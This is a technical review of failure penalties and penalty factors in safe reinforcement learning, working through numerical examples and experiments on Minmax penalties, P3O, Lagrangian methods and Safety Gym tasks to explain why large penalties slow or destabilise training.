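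The second approximation can make the penalty too small even in the deterministic chain. Suppose the agent uses Q-learning, where V(s) is the value of the best action in s. Its first penalty is 1, the amount lost on each step. It then learns that a₂ scores −1 and a₁ scores −2, so V(s₀) is −1. V(s₂) is also −1, and the highest recorded value is still the initial 0, so the penalty stays at 1 and the agent keeps choosing the unsafe state. A positive reward at the goal removes the problem. If the last step earned +1, the highest value would be 1 and the penalty would rise to 2, although any penalty above 0 would be enough. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested the algorithm only on tasks that reward the agent for reaching a goal.

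Ignoring C can make the penalty too small when failures are rare. The delivery drone in the previous section needed a penalty of about 1,000 to prefer the route with the fewest crashes, because its two safest routes differ by only 0.1 percentage points in crash risk. The formula gives 10/0.001 = 10,000. If a crash has no reward of its own, the algorithm records a lowest value of 0 and a highest of 10, and sets the penalty to 10. The fast route, with a 2% crash risk, is then worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 10 = 9.6. This is between the recorded extremes, so the penalty stays at 10 and the drone keeps taking the riskiest route. Nangue Tasse and colleagues expect an agent in a random environment to raise its penalty slowly with each accident, as its value estimates get worse, but the drone's estimates hardly get worse because 98 in 100 flights succeed.

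### How the estimate feeds back on itself

The agent's values include the penalties it has paid, and the next penalty depends on those values. Suppose that the highest value is 1, and that in one state the agent fails with probability f whatever it does, and otherwise finishes with nothing. That state is worth f·R̄. If it is the worst on record, then R̄ = f·R̄ − 1, which gives

R̄ = −1/(1 − f)

The penalty settles at 2 for f = 0.5 and at 10 for f = 0.9. For f = 1 it grows without limit. The agent learns that the doomed state is worth −1 and raises the penalty to 2, then learns that the state is worth −2 and raises the penalty to 3, and so on. In practice the growth slows as the agent learns to avoid such states. But the penalty still depends on how dangerous the worst state is, while under the formula it should depend on how much the agent's choices matter, and in the doomed state they don't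 matter.

Errors also persist, because the recorded maximum can only rise and the recorded minimum can only fall. If a value network briefly predicts 50 in a task where no policy can earn more than 10, the penalty stays at 50 or more for the rest of training. Nangue Tasse and colleagues regard the maximum as an optimistic estimate and rely on it to push the penalty past the threshold, so they add no safety margin. An overestimate does help in the deterministic chain, where the exact calculation falls short, but the size of the resulting margin is uncontrolled because it depends on the network's errors.

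### Slippery ground

The first test was a small gridworld with a goal, a patch of lava and a wall between the agent and the goal. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for each step. The slip probability was the chance that a random action replaced the agent's own. The agents used Q-learning with 10% random exploration, and the results are averages over 70 runs.

At slip probabilities of 0, 0.25 and 0.5, the agent learned successively larger penalties, all roughly between 1.25 and 2.75. Without slipping, a small penalty was enough to keep failures consistently low and returns high. With more slipping, the agent took longer, safer routes but still failed more often, which was unavoidable because it started next to the lava.

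These penalties are far below what the formula requires. Rewards span 1.1, so a diameter of only ten steps would require a penalty of 11 even with C = 1. The learned values could work because the task is easy. If the agent doesn't slip, any safe route of fewer than ten steps has a positive return, so any negative reward for lava deters it. In a separate comparison with fixed penalties, the learned penalty balanced failures and learning time well.

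A second test of randomness used the Pillar task, in which a simulated robot had to drive round one large hazard. Over five runs, the same three slip probabilities made little difference to its failures or returns, and a typical path looked similar at all three. Nangue Tasse and colleagues conclude that the penalty is robust to noise when the layout is simple. A random command for a single time step probably disturbs a rolling robot much less than a random move disturbs an agent one square from lava. Their later poster reports that noise had a stronger effect in a Safety Gym task, where it determined whether the robot learned a short or a long safe route.

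### Against methods with a cost limit

The main comparison used PointGoal1 from Safety Gym, in which a point-shaped robot drives to a goal among hazards and gets a new goal each time it arrives. The robot earns reward for approaching the goal and for reaching it. Nangue Tasse and colleagues made the task harder by ending the episode, with a reward of −1, when the robot first touched a hazard. Episodes without contact lasted 1,000 steps.

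Their baseline was Trust Region Policy Optimisation (TRPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. TRPO-Minmax is TRPO with the learned penalty. They also ran two methods that keep the cost separate from the reward. TRPO-Lagrangian adjusts a Lagrange multiplier during training, and Constrained Policy Optimisation (CPO) builds the cost limit into each update. The paper reports averages over ten runs per method, while its code repository lists three random seeds (0, 10 and 20).

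TRPO-Minmax failed much less often than the other three, which earned high returns in short episodes that tended to end in a collision. It also earned lower returns, which the paper attributes to the reward for moving towards the goal, because an agent gives up part of that reward when it goes round a hazard. A robot that survives longer has more time to reach further goals, so TRPO-Minmax's reward per step must have fallen by more than its reward per episode.

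Plain TRPO received a penalty of 1 per collision, in a task where the paper plots average returns on an axis that goes up to 12.5. The Minmax penalty is at least as large as the spread of the value estimates, so it was probably several times larger than plain TRPO's. The comparison doesn't include a TRPO agent with a large fixed penalty, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from estimating the penalty and how much from using a larger one.

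The team set the cost limit for TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO to 0, the best setting they found, and also ran both with Safety Gym's customary limit of 25. Since the episode ends at the first collision, its cost can never exceed 1, so a limit of 25 allows a collision in every episode and the constraint has no effect. According to the poster, constrained methods fail to minimise unsafe outcomes because they usually work with limits such as 25. This is a fair criticism of the customary limit but weak evidence against the methods.

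A limit of 0 is difficult for a different reason. No policy can have a cost below 0, so the multiplier in TRPO-Lagrangian never falls. It acts as a failure penalty that grows with every collision, and its effect depends on how quickly it grows. The paper does not report how large the multipliers became. *SB-TRPO* (2025), which proposes a method for such hard constraints, argues that model-free safe reinforcement learning rarely addresses them explicitly, even though safety-critical applications require them.

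The 2026 paper also reports that agents learned safe policies in high-dimensional continuous control. Its rule is even simpler, setting the penalty equal to the difference between the lowest and highest estimated state values.

### When failure does not end the episode

The theory requires every unsafe state to be terminal, and the algorithm does worse when some are not. In the original PointGoal1, the robot can drive through a hazard and keep going. Nangue Tasse and colleagues applied the penalty at every step the robot spent in a hazard. TRPO-Minmax still incurred less cost than the other methods, which had a cost limit of 25, but it struggled to earn reward.

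Much of this follows from how the penalty is calculated. A penalty meant to outweigh everything the agent could gain in an episode now applies many times. The feedback between the values and the penalty also becomes far stronger. Suppose the values range from 0 to 10, so the penalty is 10, and crossing a hazard takes 20 steps. Ignoring discounting, the crossing is worth −200. Once the value network learns this, the penalty becomes 210, the crossing is worth −4,200, and the next penalty is 4,210. The agent can stop this growth only by avoiding hazards, which leaves it few ways to reach the goal in a crowded arena.

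The algorithm also treats all unsafe states as equally bad. Nangue Tasse and colleagues suggest giving lesser harms a fraction of the penalty, so that an agent would avoid hitting a baby more strongly than breaking a vase. But the Minmax penalty can exceed the threshold, so a fraction of it may not permit the risk that a fraction of the exact threshold would. In the chain at p = 0.4, half of the formula's penalty is 5, still well above the 2.67 needed, so halving it would not change the agent's behaviour.

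## Why do large penalties make training unstable?

A large penalty does not change the best policy, but it makes that policy harder to reach with the small, noisy steps a neural network takes in training. Massiani and colleagues proved that every failure penalty above the threshold gives safe and optimal behaviour. Their theorem and the matching result for the penalty factor κ apply to exact optima, and neither covers how many steps or how much data a learner needs to get there.

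The size of the penalty hardly matters with an exact method. Massiani and colleagues computed their satellite's values by value iteration, which updates every state from known dynamics and, with γ = 0.6, shrinks the largest error by at least 40% in each sweep. If a tenfold larger penalty makes the initial error ten times larger, five more sweeps are enough to offset it. Deep reinforcement learning has no known dynamics, and its updates change weights that many states share. Massiani and colleagues warn about large penalties in that setting, but they base the warning on classical constrained optimisation and do not test it.

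### Overshooting the limit

In the one-state example, gradient ascent changes θ by the step size times the slope of the objective. The slope is 1 below the limit of 0.1 and 1 − κ above it. With a step size of 0.001 and κ = 2, θ rises by 0.001 per step until it crosses the limit, then falls by 0.001, so it stays within about 0.001 of the optimum. With κ = 100, the slope above the limit is −99, so one step lowers θ by 0.099, almost to zero, and θ takes about 99 steps to climb back. θ therefore averages about 0.05, and the agent earns about half the return that the limit allows, even though the objective still peaks at 0.1.

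At κ = 100, a step size of 0.00001 would keep θ within 0.001 of the limit, but reaching the limit from θ = 0 would take 10,000 steps instead of 100.

The damage can be much worse when the agent adjusts θ indirectly, as a network does. Suppose it learns a number x and takes the risky action with probability θ = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The slope with respect to x is the slope with respect to θ multiplied by θ(1 − θ), a factor of 0.09 at the limit. With a step size of 1 and κ = 2, the step after crossing the limit lowers θ from 0.1 to about 0.092. With κ = 100, it lowers θ to 0.000015. A change in x barely affects a probability that small, so the slope is almost zero and plain gradient ascent needs about 67,000 steps to return to the limit.

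A steep constraint has the same effect as a large factor. To first order, a step along the penalty's gradient lowers the expected cost by the step size times κ times the squared length of the cost gradient. With a step size of 0.001 and κ = 20, the cost falls by 0.02 if the gradient has length 1, and by 2 if it has length 10. For a policy that is 0.1 over the limit, the first correction is too small and the second far too large. Belouadah and colleagues therefore divide the correction in CSPO by the squared gradient length. They illustrate the overshoot with a sketch of a toy problem, but did not measure how it changes with κ. Their measurements are of CSPO itself, which took longer to recover from violations where the constraint was steep (6.2 epochs against 2.3 for a simulated humanoid). They attribute this to its smaller corrections there.

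### Curvature and the step size

A quadratic penalty has no kink, but its curvature grows with its weight β. In the one-state example, the curvature above the limit is 2β. Near the optimum, each step of size η multiplies the remaining error by 1 − 2βη. The error therefore shrinks only if η is below 1/β. With η = 0.001, β = 500 removes the error in a single step, β = 900 makes θ swing back and forth around the optimum as it settles, and β above 1,000 keeps θ from settling at all.

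Reducing η stops the swings but slows learning for parameters that have little effect on cost. Suppose the policy has another parameter, φ, which does not affect cost, and the return falls by ½φ² as φ moves away from its best value of zero. The curvature in this direction is 1 whatever β is. If the designer sets η to 1/(2β), which suits θ, the error in φ shrinks by a fraction 1/(2β) per step. Reducing the error to 1% of its initial value takes 44 steps for β = 5 and about 4,600 for β = 500. Problems whose curvature differs this much between directions are called ill-conditioned.

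For policy gradients, *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* bounds how quickly the gradient of the penalised objective can change, and the bound contains a term proportional to the penalty factor β. The paper's theorem sets the step size to the inverse of this bound, so the number of iterations grows in proportion to β. Meeting the limit to within ε requires β of order 1/ε and on the order of 1/ε⁶ sampled trajectories, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving ε therefore multiplies the number of trajectories needed for the guarantee by about 64.

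This is an upper bound on the work needed, and the paper describes part of it as conservative. In its grid-world experiment, increasing β 20,000-fold slowed convergence by less than a factor of five.

*PPO-EAL* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) argues that penalty methods, including P3O, need very large or infinite penalty factors, which often make the optimisation ill-conditioned and numerically unstable. It cites earlier work for this claim and gives it as a reason for combining a quadratic penalty with a multiplier. The claim applies to a quadratic penalty, whose error vanishes only as β goes to infinity, but not to P3O, whose κ only has to exceed a finite multiplier.

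### Noise in the gradient

The penalised gradient contains κ times an estimate of the cost gradient, so the variance of that term is proportional to κ². Because κ multiplies the signal and the noise equally, the term's relative accuracy doesn't change. But when κ is large, the noise obscures the reward gradient, which κ doesn't multiply.

Suppose the reward gradient for φ is 1, and the cost gradient estimated from a single episode has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. To bring the penalty's noise down to a tenth of the reward gradient, the agent needs 400 episodes per update when κ = 2 and a million when κ = 100.

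*Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* proves a bound with the same growth for the quadratic penalty, where the variance of the gradient estimate is at most of order β² divided by the number of trajectories in the batch. The estimate is also biased, because the gradient of a squared excess is proportional to the excess times its own gradient, and the algorithm estimates both from the same trajectories, so their errors are correlated. The paper's bound on this bias grows in proportion to β and shrinks only with the square root of the batch size.

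With the max(0, ·) penalty, noise can also determine whether the penalty applies at all. In most of their experiments, Zhang and colleagues collected the equivalent of 30 full-length episodes per update. One task allowed an average of 0.5 bombs per episode. If the number of bombs follows a Poisson distribution, the average over 30 episodes has a standard error of 0.13, about a quarter of the limit. A policy whose true average is just under the limit will therefore often exceed it in the sample and be penalized.

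With a large κ, these false alarms make the agent too cautious. Suppose that in the one-state example the agent estimates its cost from 100 sampled actions and applies the penalty whenever more than ten of them were risky. Let q be the fraction of batches in which the penalty applies, and suppose that the slopes are exact. The average slope is then 1 − κq, so θ stops drifting where q = 1/κ. For κ = 2, this happens when the penalty applies in half of the batches, at a θ of about 0.107. For κ = 100, it happens when the penalty applies in only 1% of them, at a θ of about 0.049. The agent again uses only half of its allowance, but this time the remedy is larger batches rather than a smaller step size.

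Belouadah and colleagues are right, as a matter of arithmetic, that large factors can amplify gradient errors, but they do not measure the effect in P3O or any other method. They concede that CSPO also depends on accurate cost gradients, and that these may be noisy when costs are sparse.

### Errors in the surrogate objective

P3O judges a new policy by its actions in the states that the current policy visited. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the error this causes. Let δ be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, a standard measure of how differently they choose actions. Let M be the largest average advantage, for reward or for any cost, that the new policy has in any state. The argument has four steps:

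1. By Pinsker's inequality, the two policies' action probabilities differ by at most √(2δ) in total, averaged over the current policy's states.
2. Different actions lead to different later states. The discounted frequencies of the states therefore differ by at most γ√(2δ)/(1 − γ) in total.
3. Each expectation in the objective is an average over states of something no larger than M, so it is wrong by at most Mγ√(2δ)/(1 − γ).
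4. Taking max(0, ·) of two numbers never moves them further apart. The error therefore enters once for the reward and κ times for each of the m constraints.

Together these give

error ≤ (1 + κm) · Mγ√(2δ) / (1 − γ)

which is of order κm√δ. To keep the bound fixed while κ rises tenfold, the designer has to make δ about a hundred times smaller, which means much smaller policy changes.

At realistic settings, the bound is too loose to guide the choice of κ. Zhang and colleagues used γ = 0.99 and κ = 20 and stopped each update once δ passed 0.01. With one constraint, the bound allows an error of up to 294M at these settings, while the reward term in the objective is at most M. To bring the bound down to M, δ would have to be about 0.0000001. The real error is usually far smaller, partly because M shrinks as the new policy approaches the current one.

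The theorem limits the error in a policy's score, but a wrong score need not lead to a different policy. Zhang and colleagues' inference that too large a κ lowers performance therefore does not follow from the theorem. Suppose the surrogate underestimates the cost by 0.01 and the update raises the predicted cost exactly to the limit. The new policy's true cost then exceeds the limit by 0.01 whether κ is 2 or 200. The larger κ increases the error in the policy's score from 0.02 to 2 but does not change how the agent behaves.

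### Rare, very large targets for the value network

P3O trains separate networks to predict reward and cost, and κ does not appear in the targets of either. A failure penalty is part of the reward, so it does appear in the targets. SMBPO, the algorithm of Thomas and colleagues, trains its value network to minimise the squared difference between its prediction and a target. An unsafe next state contributes −C/(1 − γ) to that target, discounted by one step.

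With a large penalty, one unsafe transition can dominate a training update. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, so that safe states have values between 0 and 100. SMBPO trains on batches of 256 transitions. Suppose one transition in a batch leads to an unsafe state and the network predicts 50 for it, while its predictions for the other 255 are each off by 10. With C = 0.11, roughly the sufficient bound for a time to failure of ten steps, the unsafe transition accounts for 13% of the squared error. With C = 100, its target is about −9,900 and it accounts for 99.97%. Each transition affects the weight update in proportion to its error, and the unsafe transition's error of 9,950 exceeds the other 255 errors combined, which total 2,550.

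The network then becomes less accurate on ordinary states as it fits the rare ones. If it cannot tell apart the states in a group near the border, the squared loss makes it predict their average value for all of them. Suppose 2% of the visits to such a group lead to a failure and the rest are worth 50. The prediction is 48.8 with C = 0.11 and −149 with C = 100, so the large penalty gives the safe states in the group a lower predicted value than any other safe state.

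In the shelf robot example, a larger penalty p makes the value drop more sharply at the edge. With a time constant of 1 and a fall that lasts 1, the exact value just past the edge is 0.632 − 0.368p, while values on the shelf stay between −1 and 0. The drop at the edge is about 0.2 at p = 5, just above the threshold of 4.4, but 366 at p = 1,000. A network with a smooth output has to fit this larger drop while preserving differences of a few hundredths between nearby values.

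SMBPO also trains two copies of its value network and uses the lower of their predictions, a common guard against overestimates. If the copies make independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation s, the lower prediction is too low by 0.56s on average. A penalty that increases the errors therefore lowers the value estimates.

These figures follow from the loss function and were not measured in a trained network. Thomas and colleagues did not measure the value network's errors, so their runs with a large fixed C cannot show whether such errors or weaker exploration slowed the growth of rewards.

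### Early accidents and lost practice

A large crash penalty p can make the self-driving car settle on staying parked before it has learned to drive safely. The larger p is, the more practice the car needs before driving has a positive expected reward. Suppose the car gets a reward of 1 per trip, and its crash rate starts at 2% and halves with every 1,000 trips. The expected reward becomes positive after 1,000 trips with p = 100, and after about 4,300 trips with p = 1,000.

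Soft actor-critic gives a bonus for varied actions, so the agent still gets some practice driving, but how much depends strongly on the penalty. At the initial crash rate, a trip is worth −1 when p = 100 and −19 when p = 1,000. With a temperature of 1, the agent chooses to drive 27% of the time when p = 100 and about once in 180 million decisions when p = 1,000.

Massiani and colleagues prove in *Viability of Future Actions* that, with such a bonus, a large enough penalty makes dangerous actions very unlikely. The proof applies to exact values, but during training the agent has only estimates. If a few early accidents make a useful action look dangerous, a large penalty keeps the agent from trying it again and getting the experience that would correct the estimate.

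Thomas and colleagues attribute the slower increase in rewards with large C to more conservative exploration. That is plausible, but the returns and violations they report don't show which states the agent visited.

### What the usual remedies repair

The one-state example, with a step size of 0.001, shows how three standard remedies deal with overshoot. Gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than a set length. Another common remedy is to divide the whole objective by 1 + κ, to keep the loss at a steady scale. Adam, the optimiser that Thomas and colleagues used, keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first average by the square root of the second.

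| Setting | Repeated fall below the limit | Steps from θ = 0 to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| κ = 2, plain gradient steps | 0.001 | 100 |
| κ = 100, plain gradient steps | 0.099 | 100 |
| κ = 100, objective divided by 1 + κ | 0.001 | 10,100 |
| κ = 100, gradient clipped to length 1 | 0.001 | 100 |
| κ = 100, Adam with its usual settings | about 0.007 | 100 |

Dividing the gradient by 1 + κ is the same as reducing the step size. It doesn't change the balance between reward and cost, because the slope above the limit is still 99 times as steep as the slope below it. With Adam, the division has almost no effect, because Adam cancels any constant that multiplies the whole gradient.

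Clipping helps in this example because it cuts the slope from −99 to −1, the same slope as for κ = 2. In effect, it lowers the penalty factor. This is harmless when a factor of 2 is enough, but it can also disable a penalty that the agent needs. Suppose a risky habit produces a gradient of +1 in 99 batches out of 100, and a failure produces a gradient of −1,000 in the remaining batch. The average is about −9, so the agent should drop the habit. After clipping to length 1, the average is +0.98, and the agent strengthens the habit instead. Clipping also shrinks every component of the gradient by the same factor. If the penalty contributes −99 for θ and the reward contributes 1 for φ, that factor is about 99, and φ hardly moves while the penalty is active.

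Adam handles that last case better because it scales each parameter separately, so φ keeps its full step. But in a real network, most weights affect both reward and cost. The penalty then dominates Adam's running average of their squared gradients, and the steps due to reward become small. In the one-state example, θ climbs by only about 0.0001 per step once the penalty has applied. If the penalty adds noise with a standard deviation of 100 to a reward gradient of 1, Adam divides both by about 100, so the noise no longer causes large jumps but still obscures the reward gradient.

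PPO's clipping, which P3O extends to the cost term, limits how much an update can improve the objective by changing an action's probability. Clipping has no effect on the first gradient step of each update, because the new and old probabilities are still equal. P3O checks the divergence δ only after each gradient step, and if it is too large, the published procedure stops the update but keeps that step. Small step sizes are therefore still necessary.

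Advantage normalisation makes a single κ usable across tasks with different units. But κ multiplies the cost advantages after they are normalised, so the variance still contains κ², and the effective penalty still rises as costs become rarer. If the reward includes the failure penalty instead, a rare failure dominates the standard deviation used for normalisation. A single advantage of −1,000 among 1,000 samples raises the standard deviation to about 32, which shrinks an ordinary difference of 1 between two actions to 0.03.

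Value normalisation keeps a value network's outputs and gradients at a manageable size by rescaling its targets to a standard deviation of 1, but it has the same weakness. In the batch of 256 with one target of −9,900, the standard deviation is about 620, so safe values, which range from 0 to 100, span only 0.16 units after rescaling. A prediction error of just 0.05 on that scale corresponds to 31 units of reward.

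Using a separate network to predict the probability of failure would keep the penalty out of the value targets, much as P3O does for costs. The agent would still have to multiply this prediction by p before weighing it against reward. With p = 1,000, an error of one percentage point in the predicted probability would shift an action's score by 10.

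## What happens in experiments when only the penalty is varied?

When only the penalty is varied, agents with small penalties tend to stay unsafe, and agents with large ones tend to lose return or train more slowly. Experiments differ in how many values in between work well. Zhang and colleagues found similar results over a wide range of κ, while researchers using a set of grid worlds found no value that made their agents both safe and useful.

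The experiments disagree partly because they varied different kinds of penalty. With perfect training, raising κ past its threshold would change nothing, whereas raising a fixed Lagrange multiplier, which penalizes every unit of cost, could keep making the agent more cautious. A fall in return at high κ therefore points to a training problem, but at a high fixed multiplier the optimal policy may itself have a lower return.

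### A penalty for entering lava

Nangue Tasse and colleagues varied the failure penalty from 0 to 5 in their lava gridworld, with a slip probability of 0.25. Each of the 70 runs lasted 10,000 episodes. The team measured how often the trained agents failed, how long their episodes lasted and how many steps they needed to converge. Agents trained with small penalties learned unsafe policies that ended episodes early, while those trained with large penalties took longer to converge.

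The plot rescales the measurements, so it shows that there is a slowdown but not how large it is. A rough calculation suggests why even a penalty of 5 could cause problems. An agent beside the lava has about a 1 in 16 chance of slipping into it when it tries to move elsewhere. With the team's learning rate of 0.1, the agent's estimate of that move's value fluctuates by about 0.06 for a penalty of 1 and 0.28 for a penalty of 5. An extra step lowers the total reward by only 0.1, so the larger fluctuation can easily hide the difference between a short route and a slightly longer one.

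The team also varied the penalty in the four-state chain, computed optimal policies by value iteration, and compared the results with the Minmax formula. This comparison with theory is direct, but the problem is small enough to solve by hand. In the lava gridworld, they compared the fixed penalties with the agent's own estimate, which is not a proven bound.

### A price on side effects

SafeLife is a set of grid worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which an agent can disrupt living patterns while doing its task. *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, an article published by the experiment-tracking software company Weights & Biases, varies the coefficient λ, which sets the penalty for such side effects. The experiments set no budget for side effects. The three sweeps appear to contain 19, 22 and 12 training runs, and the article does not give the number of random seeds per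 value of λ.

In the first task, agents had to fill marked squares with new cells without disturbing the green patterns in the way. Some agents earned moderately high reward and others caused few side effects, but none did both. The researchers combined the results into one score:

75 · reward + 25 · (1 − length/1000) − 200 · side effects

An agent that does nothing for 1,000 steps scores 0, and every trained agent scored less. The length term is never negative, so the side-effect term must have outweighed the reward term for each of them. If an agent was trained with at least as much relative weight on side effects as the score uses, doing nothing would also have earned it more training reward, ignoring discounting. Its low score would then reflect a failure to learn, whatever trade-off the designer wanted.

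The second task, removing patterns, was much easier for the agents. Below λ = 0.35, the value of λ made little difference to reward or side effects. Above it, reward dropped quickly and side effects soon fell to nearly zero. A sudden change is not surprising in itself, since a fixed penalty also causes one in the one-state example.

Reward fell before side effects did, so for a narrow range of λ the agents were worse on both counts. Perfect training could not produce this result, because an agent that earns less reward than another without causing fewer side effects scores lower at every nonnegative λ and so is never optimal. Unless the small number of runs is misleading, the agents in this range had failed to find the best policy for the penalized reward they were trained on.

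In the third task, the agent had to reach an exit through either a region of fragile green patterns or a region of robust yellow ones. The researchers varied the discount factor as well as λ, but the discount factor had only a weak effect on the score. Larger penalties reduced the side effects, but they remained substantial, and no agent reliably learned to prefer the yellow region. A larger penalty gives the agent more reason to avoid the fragile patterns, but the agent still has to learn to recognise them.

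### Fixed multipliers on eight tasks

Spoor and colleagues ran a much larger sweep in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), with four tasks at first and eight in a revised version. Four were navigation tasks for a point-shaped robot, and four were running tasks in which a simulated robot incurs a cost for exceeding a speed limit. For each task they tried 25 multipliers, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10, with ten random seeds per multiplier. They trained every agent with PPO for 35 million steps and averaged return and cost over the last 5% of training.

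The sweep alone took 2,000 training runs. At about 23 processor core-hours per run, it used some 5,750 core-hours for each task.

In every task, cost fell as the multiplier rose. Return also fell, except for small increases in two tasks, which may be due to smoothing. Spoor and colleagues then picked the multiplier at which the smoothed cost curve crossed a chosen limit and measured how agents performed at that value. They did this for two limits per task, 10 and 25 for navigation and 25 and 400 for running. The table gives averages and standard deviations over ten seeds.

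| Task | Return, stricter limit | Cost, stricter limit | Return, looser limit | Cost, looser limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 43.4 ± 3.4 | 3.9 ± 2.6 | 45.2 ± 1.1 | 4.8 ± 3.9 |
| Goal | 5.8 ± 2.8 | 8.5 ± 4.8 | 23.8 ± 0.9 | 25.5 ± 1.8 |
| Button | 0.3 ± 0.6 | 11.4 ± 2.1 | 3.8 ± 1.1 | 14.1 ± 4.9 |
| Push | 0.9 ± 0.6 | 11.9 ± 2.4 | 5.0 ± 3.5 | 28.1 ± 5.9 |
| Hopper | 1,292 ± 604 | 6.3 ± 6.3 | 1,980 ± 623 | 429 ± 199 |
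| Walker | 2,669 ± 61 | 3.0 ± 3.8 | 4,334 ± 1,189 | 410 ± 319 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,862 ± 67 | 4.8 ± 3.0 | 4,089 ± 1,972 | 284 ± 428 |
| Ant | −2,602 ± 6,697 | 0.5 ± 1.0 | 4,023 ± 982 | 506 ± 296 |

Even after this tuning, a fixed multiplier seldom brought the cost close to the limit. The average cost was above the limit in seven of the 16 cases and below a third of it in five others. Spoor and colleagues attribute some of the misses to smoothing. But a fixed multiplier would have this problem even with perfect training, because policies with very different costs can score equally at λ*, as every θ does in the one-state example.

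The half-cheetah's results at the looser limit may be an example of this. Its average cost was 284, with a standard deviation of 428, which is almost exactly what seven runs with a cost near zero and three with a cost near 950 would give. In that case, the average would satisfy the limit of 400 even though no run had a cost near 400, and an engineer who deployed one agent would get either a very cautious robot or one that far exceeded the limit.

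The ant's results at the stricter limit are better evidence of unreliable training. With the fixed multiplier, its average return was −2,602, with a standard deviation of 6,697, while agents whose multiplier changed during training averaged over 3,300 within the same limit. An ant that stood still would have stayed under the speed limit and should have avoided such a negative return, so some of the fixed-multiplier agents must have learned policies that were poor even on the objective they were trained on.

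These standard deviations measure how much the final results differ between runs, not how much an agent's cost swings during one run. They also don't show whether the differences come from noisy gradients, poor exploration or errors in the value network. Since every agent trained for the same number of steps, the final averages don't show whether an agent with a larger multiplier would have reached the same result with more training.

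### Changing the multiplier after training

An experiment that leaves the network's weights alone can separate a penalty's effect on behaviour from its effect on learning. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that adapt to a new task by reading a record of their own attempts, with no further training. A second output of the network predicts the immediate cost ĉ of each action. At deployment, the agent multiplies the probability of each action by

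e^(−λĉ)

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If two actions are equally likely and their predicted costs differ by 1, a λ of 0.3 reduces the riskier one to 43%, and a λ of 3 reduces it to 5%.

Kwon and colleagues tested eight fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000, in roughly threefold steps, to choose an upper limit for a multiplier that changes after each episode. In CarGoal, where a simulated car can't sense the goal or the hazards until it reaches them, none of the eight met their rule for preserving return. No weights changed during this test, so noisy gradients and unstable updates can't have caused the lost return.

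Raising the penalty factor λ provably never raises the expected predicted cost for a given record of past attempts. But the predicted cost ĉ covers only the next step, so an action that looks harmless now may lead to a hazard later, and no value of λ can correct for what the prediction leaves out.

### Varying κ and related settings

Zhang and colleagues reach the most favourable conclusion about tuning. They plot P3O's results for several values of κ and conclude that performance is stable over "a wide range of κ" once advantages are normalised. They do not quantify this range in the text, so it is hard to compare with the 100-fold range that Spoor and colleagues tested.

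Their main experiments give some indirect support. They used κ = 20 for every task, although the tasks had very different scales. A simulated ant that had to circle inside a narrow safe region earned a return of 254, with a cost of 46 against a limit of 50. A point-shaped robot that collected apples among bombs earned 4.6, with a cost of 0.51 against a limit of 0.5. Each result is an average over five seeds after 10 million steps. When they changed the ant's cost limit, its cost settled at the new limit each time.

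A cost that settles at the limit suggests that κ = 20 was large enough by the end of training. It doesn't show how far κ was above the threshold, or how much larger it could have been before it harmed training. The κ of 5 in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* also worked well, as the theory would predict if both values were above the thresholds.

Other recent papers vary settings that only resemble κ. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, introduced IP3O, a version of P3O that also rewards the agent a little for staying below the limit. If x is the excess over the limit, IP3O subtracts η·x when x is positive and

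η · α(e^(x/α) − 1)

when x is negative. The second expression is negative, so subtracting it raises the agent's score. The factor η plays the role of κ, while α sets how large the reward for caution can become.

Their ablation experiments vary α and the cost limit but not η, which their theorem requires only to be at least the largest Lagrange multiplier. Varying η would be informative because the theorem fails in the one-state example. The penalty has no kink at the limit, so for η above 1 the best θ is 0.1 − α·ln η, provided this is not negative. With α = 0.05 and η = 2, the agent takes the risky action with probability 0.065 instead of 0.1. A larger η, unlike a larger κ, makes even a perfectly trained agent more cautious.

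Hazra and colleagues tested α on the half-cheetah and a simulated humanoid, with a cost limit of 25. The agents earned more reward at α = 0.1 but often exceeded the limit, while α = 0.5 was best at keeping them within it. Higher values improved little on this. The formula also predicts that cost falls as α rises, but the effect should be small. If η is ten times the multiplier and return rises at a constant rate with cost, the best policy is 0.23 units of cost below the limit at α = 0.1 and 1.15 units below it at α = 0.5. This margin mainly helps an agent whose cost fluctuates around the limit.

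Belouadah and colleagues varied the strength of CSPO's correction, also called α, on a navigation task. Here α is roughly the fraction of the current excess cost that the correction is meant to remove. Larger values returned the agent to safety sooner but temporarily reduced its reward. The correction disappears once the cost is within the limit, and a separate multiplier sets the long-run penalty, which would explain why the loss was temporary.

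To compare algorithms, they also measured the fraction of training epochs in which an agent exceeded its limit and the number of epochs it took to recover. Final return and cost cannot show whether large penalties cause oscillation. A sweep of κ using these two measures would show this much more directly.

### Does normalisation explain the disagreement?

Normalisation cannot be the whole explanation, because Spoor and colleagues normalised too and still found that the best multiplier varied with the task and the cost limit. They used a method that Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, introduced to make tuning independent of the numerical scales of reward and cost. If g_R and g_C are the gradients of return and cost, the policy moves in the direction

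(1 − u)·g_R − u·β·g_C

where u = λ/(1 + λ) and β is the length of g_R divided by the length of g_C. At λ = 1, both terms have the same length.

With this rescaling, the cost term is always λ times as long as the reward term, so with exact gradients the two can cancel only at λ = 1, unless both are zero. At λ = 0.5 the reward term would outweigh the cost term until the return stopped improving, and at λ = 2 the cost term would outweigh the reward term until the cost stopped falling. With an ordinary multiplier, training can settle at a compromise at other values of λ, because the gradients change length as the policy changes. In practice, noise in the gradient estimates adds to their measured lengths. If noise makes up most of both lengths, β stays close to the ratio of the noise levels, and λβ behaves more like an ordinary multiplier.

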